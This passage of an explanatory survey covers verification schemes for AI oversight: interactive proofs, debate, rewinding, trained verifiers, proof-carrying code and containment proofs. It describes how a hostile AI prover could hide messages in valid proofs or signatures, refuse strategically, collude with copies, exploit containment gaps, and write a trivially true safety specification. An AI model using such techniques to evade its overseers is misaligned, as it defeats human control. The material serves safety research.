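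For example, suppose the oracle squares its input in the field of 101 numbers, and the procedure queries it at 3 and then 5. Then G is 2X + 1, which equals 3 at X = 1 and 5 at X = 2, and F is (2X + 1)². A prover falsely claiming that the square of 5 is 26 could commit to 4X² + 5X, which equals 9 at X = 1 and 26 at X = 2. If the verifier draws u = 10, then G(u) is 21 and the oracle answers 37, but the false polynomial gives 46. As in sumcheck, the true and false polynomials agree at only a few points. Here they agree at no more than two, so any such false polynomial passes the check with probability at most 2/101.

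Any database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind. But computing the polynomial at a random point generally requires reading the whole database, so someone trustworthy has to do that work. A lawyer cannot answer queries at such points. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

Another solution is for the oracle to digitally sign each question together with its answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) independently study this approach. The prover then has to show that it has a validly signed answer to every question and that these answers lead to the output. Checking this is an ordinary computation. The cheat from the contract example no longer works, because the prover would have to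 forge the lawyer's signature on the bad clause. This approach requires neither robustness nor further queries, but soundness is only computational, and the signer has to be honest and keep the signing key secret.

The drawback is that a model can predict a lawyer's answer but not the signature on it, so the lawyer has to answer all 10,000 questions once. Signatures therefore suit databases, laboratory instruments and judgements that many auditors will want to check later. In Goldwasser and Kalai's scheme the prover can also update a short proof after every step, which suits an AI system that works with people over a long period.

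They give a similar scheme for robust procedures with unsigned answers, but the verifier needs a secret key that determines which answers it will check. They prove that no deterministic public verifier can do this with short public parameters and few queries, even if the procedure only takes a majority vote. A prover that knows which answers the verifier will check can report those correctly and falsify others.

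Chiesa and colleagues' main concern was privacy. They prove that, without signatures, no general method can verify such claims while keeping the underlying data secret. For example, a verifier that asks a laboratory whether a drug company's molecule binds to its target has to reveal the molecule. With signed results, the company can prove that the molecule passed the test without revealing its structure.

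### Debate between two provers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing claims before a verifier, usually a person. In the contract example, an honest opponent points out the bad clause, and the lawyer reads only that clause. The impossibility proof does not apply to debate, because the cheating prover cannot control what its opponent says.

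Irving and colleagues proved that a verifier can settle any PSPACE claim this way if the debaters have unlimited computing power, and their result relativizes. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras extended the theory to debaters limited to polynomial time, with a constant number of questions to the human judge.

The guarantee requires one debater to be honest and able to find the other's mistakes. If both debaters argue that the contract is fine, neither points out the bad clause. Chen and colleagues therefore object that debate relies on properly motivated models of equal ability, one of them truthful. Irving and colleagues themselves noted that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how this can fail when a dishonest debater gives an argument so long and tangled that the honest one cannot find the flaw, despite knowing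 that the argument is wrong.

A single-prover protocol works without an honest opponent but requires a robust procedure, a special oracle or signed answers. In the example of the contract with one bad clause, the lawyer has to read nearly everything under every method here except debate.

Experiments with language models give debate limited support. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) summarises two of them. Kenton and colleagues found that verifiers did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but gained relatively little over working alone. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the debaters made the verifier more accurate, whereas training a single adviser did not. Both experiments used trained models as provers, so their results show how those models argued and provide little evidence about a pair that colludes.

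### Restoring the prover to a saved state

Kilian and Rubinfeld's results on provers with limited memory apply to a model that its operator restarts from a saved state. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses such restarts to replace the hash in Chen and colleagues' cryptographic protocol.

In their protocol, the prover encodes its record of the computation as a long string but does not send it. Each time the verifier wants to read an entry, it restores the prover to the moment just after the prover fixed the string, then asks for that entry. No answer can depend on the other questions, so the effect is the same as if the prover had written down the whole string in advance.

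The protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. For a robust procedure, the verifier needs about 1/ε oracle queries. After the verifier reads the procedure once, its remaining work depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. This is much less work than the other statistically sound protocols require. But Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a cheating prover has outside storage that the operator does not reset.

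Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small neural network that guesses the digit from six pixels of an image and is right 59.4 per cent of the time. The procedure gave it many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a given digit. For 50 images, they increased the number of views from 256 to 67 million.

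| Views | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to run the procedure directly | Verifier's time, compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 times |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 times |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 times |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 times |

The figures are medians, for an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The number of queries hardly changes because the median robustness stayed between 30 and 32 per cent. At 1 per cent robustness, the same rule would require 2,828 queries. On the larger cases, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the procedure directly. The direct runs only looked up stored guesses, so with a slow or expensive oracle, the verifier would have an advantage over direct runs at much smaller sizes.

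The prover was an ordinary program that followed the rules, so the experiment measured the resources the protocol used and did not test its soundness, which rests on the theorem. The task was also easy. Guan and colleagues chose images with at least 12.5 per cent robustness at the smallest size, and they note that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover from about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when a procedure does more with the answers than count them. Nobody has yet shown that realistic tasks of that kind are robust enough.

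### Fixed verifiers and trained verifiers

All the verifiers in these theorems follow fixed rules, so a trained model can act as the prover without weakening the guarantee. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed *self-proving models* in 2024. They train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

For example, suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It can also output the coefficients 1 and −1 as a proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 must also divide 53, so none can be larger than 53. The verifier therefore rejects every wrong answer, however the model was trained.

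Training affects only completeness. Chen and colleagues note that self-proving models keep the standard definition of soundness but relax completeness, so the model has to succeed only on average over some distribution of questions. A badly trained model gives answers that the verifier rejects, which wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. The method works only for claims that already have an interactive proof.

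Hammond and Adam-Day address tasks for which nobody can write such a verifier. In their main example, a powerful model writes a program to meet a description in ordinary language, and a weaker, trusted model must decide whether the program meets it. The weaker model learns from labelled examples what to ask and when to accept. They call the result a *neural interactive proof*, and they tested several versions on a small graph isomorphism problem and on code validation with large language models.

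The idea grew out of *prover-verifier games*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021. One neural network, the prover, sends a single message to another, the verifier, which accepts or rejects and is rewarded in training for correct decisions. They tried the game only with small models and problems. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained language models to play it over several rounds of reinforcement learning, mainly to make solutions easier for people to follow. During training the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool with adversarial attacks.

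Researchers hope that the verifier will be complete and sound when the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither player can improve. Anil and colleagues proved this under restrictions on the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day show that it does not always hold without those restrictions. They construct a problem that has a valid (complete and sound) proof system, but an equilibrium of the game need not be valid, and a valid system need not be an equilibrium. Even perfect training might therefore produce an unsound verifier.

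They designed new games to correct this, with more rounds or a second prover. In theory, these games could cover the same classes as ordinary interactive proofs, which are PSPACE with one prover and NEXP with two. These results apply to ideal players, and nobody can tell from a training run whether a neural network plays ideally.

The training objective also matters. A verifier that always accepts a false claim on one input in a thousand has an average error of 0.1 per cent, but a prover that can choose the input will fool it every time. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore also consider training the verifier to minimise its worst-case error, which is closer to soundness. In practice, the training covers only the examples in the data and the provers that took part.

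For the graph problem, Goldreich and colleagues' fixed verifier has a proven error bound that holds for every prover. With a trained verifier, one can only count its mistakes in tests. If it rejects all of 3,000 randomly chosen false claims from one prover, its error rate against that prover on similar claims is probably below 0.1 per cent. A different prover, or the same one after more training, might find a false claim that the verifier accepts every time.

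## What a hostile prover can still do when every accepted proof is valid

A sound verifier never accepts a false claim, but a hostile prover can still choose which right answer to send when a question has several. It can also refuse to answer, and it may be able to choose when to answer.

RSA-260 is a small example of this. It is the product of two 130-digit primes, and Eric Lu posted one of them. If he had agreed with a friend that the larger prime would mean yes and the smaller one no, the post would have given the friend one bit of information that nobody else could read. There is no sign that he did this. If the challenge had asked for the smaller prime, he could not have sent a message through his choice of prime.

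### Counting the choices

A prover might be asked to satisfy a formula that is true when exactly one of a and b is true, exactly one of c and d, and exactly one of e and f. Eight of the 64 possible assignments make it true, because a, c and e can each take either value and together they determine b, d and f. The prover can therefore use a, c and e to send any three-bit message. To send 101, it makes a and e true and c false, then sets b, d and f to match. The verifier correctly accepts this assignment.

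If N answers would pass the check, the prover can send up to log₂N bits by choosing among them. Refusal is one more option, which brings the total in this example from eight to nine, or about 3.2 bits. Timing can add more bits than either. If the prover may answer in any second of a ten-minute period, it has 8 × 600 + 1 = 4,801 options, or about 12.2 bits.

Formal proofs usually leave the prover much more room. Ten steps that do not depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so the choice of order can encode nearly 22 bits, and the prover also chooses the names, the lemmas and the general approach. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, found with the model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with colleagues and Claude, posted versions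 with about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), these versions prove exactly the same theorems as the original. Nobody has suggested that any of these proofs hides anything, but a checker that only tests validity does not distinguish between them.

The prover's choice can do harm even if nobody is waiting for a secret message. Suppose one in a million of the programs that satisfy a specification has a dangerous flaw that the specification doesn't cover. A program picked at random from the valid ones will almost certainly not have the flaw. But a hostile prover that can search through them needs only about 20 bits of choice to send a flawed one every time.

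### Recovering an answer one bit at a time

One defence is to tell people only that the answer passed, without showing it to them. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, imagines a genie that is far cleverer than humanity and wants to destroy it. The genie is confined to a bottle and can communicate only through a filter. Letting every valid answer through would be unsafe, because a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis might also contain a threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence.

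Christiano's filter therefore checks the answer, withholds it, and reports only a single bit indicating whether the genie succeeded. It accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as the first ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends, so the genie cannot send information through its timing.

People can still recover a whole proof from such reports. They first ask whether a proof of length 1 exists, then one of length 2, and so on until the filter reports yes. They then find the proof one symbol at a time. Each question goes to a new genie, which has to give the filter a suitable proof to get a yes.

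For example, suppose the shortest valid proofs are the strings 0110 and 1011. The table shows the questions and answers when every genie does its best and when one genie withholds a proof it has found.

| Question | Every genie does its best | One genie withholds a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Length 1, 2 or 3? No each time | Length 1, 2 or 3? No each time |
| 4 | Length 4? Yes | Length 4? Yes |
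| 5 | Begins with 0? Yes | Begins with 0? No (false) |
| 6 | Begins with 00? No | Begins with 10? Yes |
| 7 | Begins with 010? No | Begins with 100? No |
| 8 | Is it 0110? Yes | Is it 1010? No |
| Result | 0110 | 1011 |

The procedure takes about two questions per bit. If every genie does its best, the result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs they can find, so no genie has chosen it.

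For a proof a trillion bits long, two trillion questions at ten minutes each would take about 38 million years. Christiano also describes a method that needs only about 80 questions. The questioner first finds the right length in about 40 questions by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. The questioner then adds random constraints, each of which about half of all possible strings satisfy. If there are N valid proofs, k constraints leave about N/2ᵏ of them, and the questioner needs another 40 or so questions to find the k that leaves just one.

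In the six-letter formula, three constraints might be that exactly one of a and c is true, that c and e have the same value, and that an odd number of a, c and e are true. Only one of the eight assignments satisfies all three: a is true, and c and e are false. The filter can now let the whole answer through, because only one answer will pass. This method gives a random valid proof instead of the first one, but the genies still can't choose it.

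Neither method makes the answer safe if most valid answers are dangerous. In Christiano's example, almost all the cancer cures that satisfy a specification might also wipe out humanity.

### Why the genies have to be motivated

The filter reports yes only after receiving a valid proof, so a yes is never false. A no is less informative, because the genie may have found a proof and withheld it. In the table, one false no is enough to change the result from 0110 to 1011. In general, the genies may need a false no for each position where the proof they want has a 1 and an earlier proof has a 0.

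Christiano relied on incentives to prevent this. The bottle's owner frees a genie after a yes and destroys it after a no, and each genie is supposed to want its own release more than anything. He thought an AI could be given a similar goal, such as getting somebody to press a reward button before a punishment button, and that this would be much easier than giving it good goals.

Readers objected that the genies could coordinate without communicating, since each could work out what others in its position would do. A few would sacrifice themselves to get a harmful proof out, and the AI that escaped as a result would serve all their goals. Christiano replied that no genie would agree to this if it cared only about its own release. A later comment suggested that the genies might commit to the plan before knowing which of them would have to sacrifice themselves. Christiano answered that he had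 learned much since writing the post and that the scheme does not work, and he added a note to the post saying that it "doesn't work at all".

A narrow output channel does not remove this problem. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists proposed safeguards for an AI that only answers questions, including limiting it to yes-or-no answers and resetting it after every question. A reset erases a prover's memory, but copies with the same goals can still arrive at the same plan independently.

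Soundness was attractive because it made the prover's goals irrelevant. The prover's goals matter again in Christiano's scheme, because the filter has no proof that a "no" answer is correct.

### Proving the "no" answers

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Christiano's post appeared, proposed using interactive proofs instead of incentives. A prover that answers yes still supplies the proof it found. A prover that answers no must use sumcheck to show that no suitable proof exists. If the prover does neither, the verifier learns nothing and the search stops.

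In the table's example, the false "no" would now fail, because the prover would have to establish that no valid proof of length 4 begins with 0, although 0110 does. The verifier can only end up with 0110 or no result, apart from sumcheck's small error probability and as long as the verifier's coins stay unpredictable.

This greatly increases the honest prover's work, because running sumcheck directly takes exponential computation, which is infeasible even for a formal proof of a few lines. Christiano's scheme required only the shortest proof that the genies could find. When a reader suggested requiring a proof that no shorter one existed, Christiano replied that a hundred clever people working for a hundred years could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, but he very much doubted that they could prove they had found its shortest proof.

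Ruling out other answers takes much less work when mathematics already guarantees that the answer is unique. Nobody has to search for other prime factorisations of RSA-260, because every whole number greater than 1 has only one, apart from the order of the primes.

A hostile prover can still refuse to give a proof, and it may be impossible to tell why. Even an honest prover will often fail to find a hard proof, so a missing proof is poor evidence of hostility. Suppose engineers ask for safety proofs of three controller designs, all of which satisfy the specification. A hostile prover could prove only the design with a weakness the specification doesn't cover, and the engineers would probably build that one. If they ask for 20 proofs that the prover could supply, it can choose among 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of proofs and refusals.

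The 2022 proposal calls strategic refusal a potentially fatal obstacle. It suggests giving different AIs problems of different difficulty to find out which ones are holding back, and replacing or modifying any that seem to be. The questioners could also decide in advance what they will ask after each possible result. That would stop them from improvising under the prover's influence, but the prover would still decide which results they got. These measures may help, but none gives a guarantee like soundness.

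Timing is easier to deal with. The verifier can treat a late answer as a refusal and report only at the deadline. This fixes the timing of the reported bit, but the machine may still have other side channels.

### Messages hidden in signatures and proofs

Cryptographers have studied hidden messages in valid data since the 1980s. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the problem to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The country that hosts the monitoring equipment wants to read every message to check that it contains only the agreed data. The country that receives the messages wants to be sure that nobody has forged them, so the equipment encrypts them in a way that the host can decode but not imitate.

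Simmons noticed that the same message could have two encrypted versions. The host would decode either one and find what it expected, while the receiver would learn an extra bit from which version the equipment had sent. He called this a *subliminal channel*. In his original version, each hidden bit removed one bit of protection against forgery. If there are 16 bits of protection, a forgery has a 1 in 65,536 chance of succeeding, and hiding four bits raises that to 1 in 4,096.

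Some digital signature schemes let the signer hide messages in valid signatures. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer draws a random number for every message, and different numbers give different valid signatures. The signer can send a secret by using it in place of the random number.

For example, take the prime 23, the base 5 and the secret key 6. The public key is 8, the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23. To sign the message 13 and hide the number 7, the signer does the following:

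1. Compute 5⁷ and take the remainder on division by 23, which gives x = 17.
2. Find the y for which 6x + 7y leaves remainder 13 on division by 22, which gives y = 3.

Anyone can check the signature (17, 3) by confirming that 8¹⁷ × 17³ and 5¹³ both leave remainder 21 when divided by 23. An accomplice who knows the secret key can also solve the equation in step 2 for the hidden number h. Since 6 × 17 + 3h must leave remainder 13 when divided by 22, h is 7. With keys of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one, and Simmons argues that detecting it would be as hard for outsiders as breaking the signature scheme.

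Zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness because they need randomness. In *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat describe an auctioneer who sells a series of prints through secret bids and gives a zero-knowledge proof of who won each sale. A dishonest auctioneer could agree with one bidder beforehand that certain bits of each proof will encode the winning bid, which would help that bidder in later sales. The other bidders would see only valid proofs. The paper cites a result that any randomness in a message allows communication that honest observers cannot detect.

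Their solution confines the randomness to a preparatory stage, before anyone has chosen the claims to prove. Each verifier sends the prover one message in a sealed envelope, and together they set up the prover's keys. From then on, the prover may only broadcast to everyone, and exactly one proof is acceptable for each *witness*, the secret information that shows a claim to be true. The verifiers must be able to check that the proof they received is the only one the prover could have sent, so a promise to stop using randomness would not be enough.

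The method works only for claims that have a single witness, or for which the prover cannot find a second one. The claim that a graph can be coloured with three colours does not qualify, because swapping the colours turns one colouring into five others. The prover can then choose among six witnesses, which gives it about 2.6 bits of freedom. The six-letter formula does not qualify either, because it has eight satisfying assignments. Fair zero knowledge thus removes the prover's choice of how to present a witness but not its choice of witness, which accounts for most of the freedom in a long formal proof or a program.

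*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, by Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, later replaced the envelopes with a single public message from each side during preparation. It also gave a precise test for hidden communication, in which the sender receives a random bit and the receiver tries to guess it from their exchange. The protocol passes if the probability that the receiver guesses correctly and an observer accepts the exchange is not noticeably above one half.

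Only one of the two parties, the prover or the verifier, has to be honest during the preparation, so an honest verifier can get this protection even against a prover that was hostile from the start. But the definition ignores exchanges that the observer rejects. A prover can therefore still send a bit by failing on purpose when the bit is 1 and succeeding when it is 0, although everyone can see the failure.

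### What a single bit is worth

If people never see the proof and ask only one question, most of these problems disappear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered such a device under the name *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*, after the standard axioms of set theory. ("Oracle" here means an AI that only answers questions, not the black box of complexity theory.)

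He presents the idea as a dialogue. Alice proposes one restriction after another, such as a sealed chamber on the Moon and answers of only a few bits, and Bob finds a weakness in each. She ends with an AI that tries to prove a theorem people chose beforehand. A verifier checks the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees this might work but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that would save the world.

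Bob's reason is that MIRI's researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need. He estimates that such a box would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but theirs by only a week or a month. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would regain the wide choice of outputs that the box was supposed to remove.

Alice's question now has an answer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the day after the proof's release. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory is consistent.

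This resembles the last stage of Alice's device, since the question was fixed in advance and a very reliable verifier accepted the proof. But the prover was nothing like an AI in a sealed box. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he guided Claude to a promising setting and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The success shows that an AI can help answer such a question, but it doesn't test whether an isolated, hostile AI would.

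The reactions suggest that mathematicians want much more than to know that the hypothesis is true. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years. Rubinstein has started a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still assumes thirteen steps without proof. A one-bit filter would have withheld all of this material. Readers of Christiano's post raised the same point in 2010. One asked what a proof would add to simply assuming the hypothesis, and another replied that proofs of such problems usually bring more general advances, as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

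Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. He wrote that its methods should generalise to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This is compatible with Bob's objection, because Bob never claimed that the Riemann hypothesis would be too hard for an AI. Even if a machine is extremely good at proving theorems, a single yes from it may do nothing to protect people from other machines.

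"Useless" is too strong for software, though. If engineers have already written a program and stated what it must never do, they need only one reliable bit to know whether they can run it on that basis. They don't need to understand the proof, and the prover has no influence on the program. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries were likewise about existing code. In 2017, Sarma and Hay suggested that mathematical oracles could help prove that parts of an AI system work correctly, which would make the bit useful for safety too.

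The difficulty returns when the engineers want the prover to write the program, because they then have to accept more than one bit from it. They could leave the prover no choice by asking for the first valid program in a fixed order, such as shortest first. But the shortest valid program may leave out everything the engineers wanted but forgot to specify.

Bob's point about finding the right question therefore still holds. A proof checker helps people only with questions they can state exactly, and they cannot safely let a hostile prover choose the question. The most ambitious use in the 2022 proposal was requesting designs for molecular machines, and its author did not know whether anyone could write the specification.

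## AI safety proposals that rely on checked proofs

In current proposals for provable AI safety, an AI submits a program, a plan or a single action, which takes effect only if it passes a trusted check. The check does not control what the AI does by other routes. The theory of interactive proofs assumes there are no other routes, but a proposal for real machines must include a way to block them.

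### Gates that open only for a proof

Necula and Lee's 1996 proofs mostly concerned which parts of memory a program could access. Tegmark and Omohundro use "proof-carrying code" for any software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets a formal specification. Some of the specifications they want are fairly easy to write, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Others are much harder, such as a requirement that an AI never lie, escape or invent a biological weapon.

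They also extend the idea from programs to machines through *provable contracts*, their term for secure hardware that checks that a formal rule is met before it lets a device act. Without a suitable proof, a graphics processor would not run a program, a DNA synthesiser would not make a sequence, and a drone would not take off. Further contracts would control who may change the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

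This scheme relies on hardware instead of assuming that the prover can only send messages. Processors refuse to run a program unless it comes with a proof that it won't misuse a network or a robot. This works only if all sufficiently powerful hardware checks these proofs, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for a global standard. They also want proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack on it, which they list as a research problem.

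A harder problem is how to run the AI that finds the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, write the code and search for the proofs. But those networks have to run somewhere before the proofs exist, and hardware that runs only proved code would not run them. One possible solution is to prove a property of the program that runs the network, such as that it sends the network's output only to a proof checker. This would not require a proof about the network itself.

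In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports progress on getting models to write code together with its proof. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. In 2026, Claude wrote much longer proofs about software libraries.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only a proof of safety is good enough. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a very capable AI may find it. This is right in principle, because checking every state would itself be a proof. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than anyone could check. A system may therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it. Failing to find a proof would leave people without a guarantee, but it wouldn't show that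 the system has a flaw.

An earlier paper, *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021), suggests that people store a reference copy of an approved ethics module on a blockchain and let an AI leave its sandbox only after an interactive proof that its own copy matches. The paper also suggests giving each ethical axiom and each rule of inference its own prime number. A behaviour that follows from axioms numbered 2 and 3 and a rule numbered 5 gets their product, 30. A behaviour whose number shares no factor with those of the axioms and rules counts as forbidden.

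Carlson wants an error probability as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but the suggested procedure for comparing the two ethics modules does not achieve it. The verifier picks random numbers, the prover evaluates both modules at those numbers, and the verifier accepts if the results agree. A dishonest prover can report the same result twice. The verifier could evaluate both modules itself, but then it wouldn't need a prover, and it still wouldn't know whether the AI runs the copy it presented.

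Carlson acknowledges that there is not yet a general way to state ethical axioms precisely, and calls the methods necessary but not sufficient for safety. The sandbox has to contain the AI until it passes the test, and the interactive proof does not make the sandbox more secure.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a blog post by a former doctoral student of Necula, stays closer to the 1996 scheme. It describes AI agents that sell each other useful code, with the buyer checking a proof before installing anything. The post notes that a proof can rule out leaks through timing, which a sandbox usually can't. What the seller did while writing the code doesn't affect the buyer's protection, but it may matter a great deal to everyone else.

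### Modelling the AI's effects

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring several such proposals together under one name. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
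- a verifier, which gives a proof, or a bound on the probability, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Formally, the AI is a policy π, a rule that turns the history of its observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of possible probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number.

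The world model returns a set because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to everything. For example, when a delivery robot approaches a door, a person may or may not step out. The model can include every probability from 0 to 1, and the verifier then has to show that the robot is safe whichever probability is correct.

World models will contain errors, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for them. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 10,000 steps, this bound is 99 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. The calculation is less reassuring if the AI is hostile, because it can look for plans that lead to situations where the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system for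 signs that the model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

Their definition requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Read literally, the requirement would include anything the AI does while it searches for a proof, if the search counts as part of the system. Breaking into another computer during the search, for example, would be a relevant effect.

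The formal definition is narrower because a policy affects the world only through its actions, so the model includes a side effect of the computation only if somebody has listed it as an action. The search that produces the guarantee also runs before the guarantee exists. To cover the search, people would need a separate guarantee for the searching system before they switched it on.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a safer way to run the search, using a prover that interacts only with a formal theorem-proving program, can only add facts to a library, and learns only from mathematics and computer science. They argue that such a prover could take no action that meaningfully affects the real world and would know little about it. Their proposal makes the message-only assumption again but adds a training plan to support it. So far, AI companies have instead built general-purpose systems, and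 the models that proved the most in 2026, such as Claude, know a great deal about people and networks. Even a prover confined to a proof checker could exploit bugs like those in Lean's kernel.

The framework requires the verifier to approve every output, but whoever builds the system chooses how to contain the AI.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a programme that Dalrymple originally led. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the original aim in 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA (2025) cancelled a competition for a team to develop the AI capabilities that the plan needed. Frontier models had improved so quickly that the agency expected many of those capabilities to arrive anyway.

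Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme, which has moved towards applications. ARIA expected to begin with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Its *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware correct. Their targets range from the code on Android devices to the containment of AI agents. These projects are less ambitious than modelling everything an AI might affect, but engineers can plausibly write specifications for them. The work on containment would also mean proving that the AI is isolated instead of assuming it.

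### An AI that may take any action

An AI agent usually acts through a *framework*, ordinary software that turns a model's output into operations such as reading a file or calling a tool. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework and nothing about the model.

Their proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body that returns an action of one of a fixed list of types. Dafny, which checks the proof, has to allow for every value the procedure could return. The result therefore holds for every possible sequence of actions, much as soundness holds for every possible prover.

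At each step, the AI chooses an action a, and the framework produces a *boundary event* e and moves from state s to a new state s′. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) says whether that step is acceptable. For example, suppose the AI may read files only in the folder /work. If it asks for /work/notes.txt, the framework produces a "read" event. If it asks for /private/keys.txt, the framework produces an event that has no effect. The policy requires the path in every "read" event to begin with /work. The policy restricts what the framework does, while the AI may ask for anything.

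The theorem concerns a simple abstract model of the framework, M, and a more detailed one, I. It has two conditions:

- **A1.** In M, every step satisfies the policy for M, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- **A2.** I *refines* M. The two start in matching states. From matching states, every step that I can take has a counterpart in M with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the step in M satisfies the policy for M, the step in I satisfies the policy for I.

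If A1 and A2 both hold, every step of I satisfies its policy, however the AI chooses its actions. For any run of I, the starting states match, so by A2 some step of M matches the first step of I, another matches the next, and so on. These steps form a run of M with the same actions. By A1, every step of that run satisfies the policy for M, so by the last part of A2, every step of the run of I satisfies the policy for I.

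The argument is short, and most of the effort goes into establishing A1 and A2 for an actual framework. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework, with an interface of four types of action. Their policy lets an agent read only within its workspace, call only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. They ran their method four times on two example workflows. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, and checking each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

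The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to the running system, Moon and Varshney add a premise, called *effect exclusivity*, that every external effect available to the agent passes through the framework's typed actions and appears in the model as an event. This is the message-only assumption, with actions in place of messages. Dafny does not prove the premise, and they list it as part of the trusted base.

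They say it could be false if the agent can call Python directly or has some other access to files or the network, because the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does there. The theorem also doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or faults in the hardware. The detailed model leaves out timing, side channels and operations that run at the same time.

An ordinary file link can cause a mismatch. Suppose a policy checks only the text of a file's path, and the /work folder contains a link to a private file elsewhere. When the agent requests the link, the resulting "read" event satisfies the policy, and the agent gets the private file.

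The policy may also leave out something important. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications as well as the proofs, so an untrusted prover helped decide what counted as safe. They normally hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property, so that the specification would not merely describe what the code already did. In a comparison without this precaution, they gave the model a template that did not fit one of the workflows. The model left the relevant record empty, which made a rule about every entry in it trivially true, and the specification passed all three quality tests. They conclude that the method also needs a test for rules that are true only because they apply to nothing.

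The guarantee is also less useful when the list of permitted actions is broad. If one permitted action is to run any command, the AI can do almost anything without breaking the policy. The policy can control whether the AI sends a message to a person, but not whether the message is honest or manipulative.

### Plans that pass a check before they run

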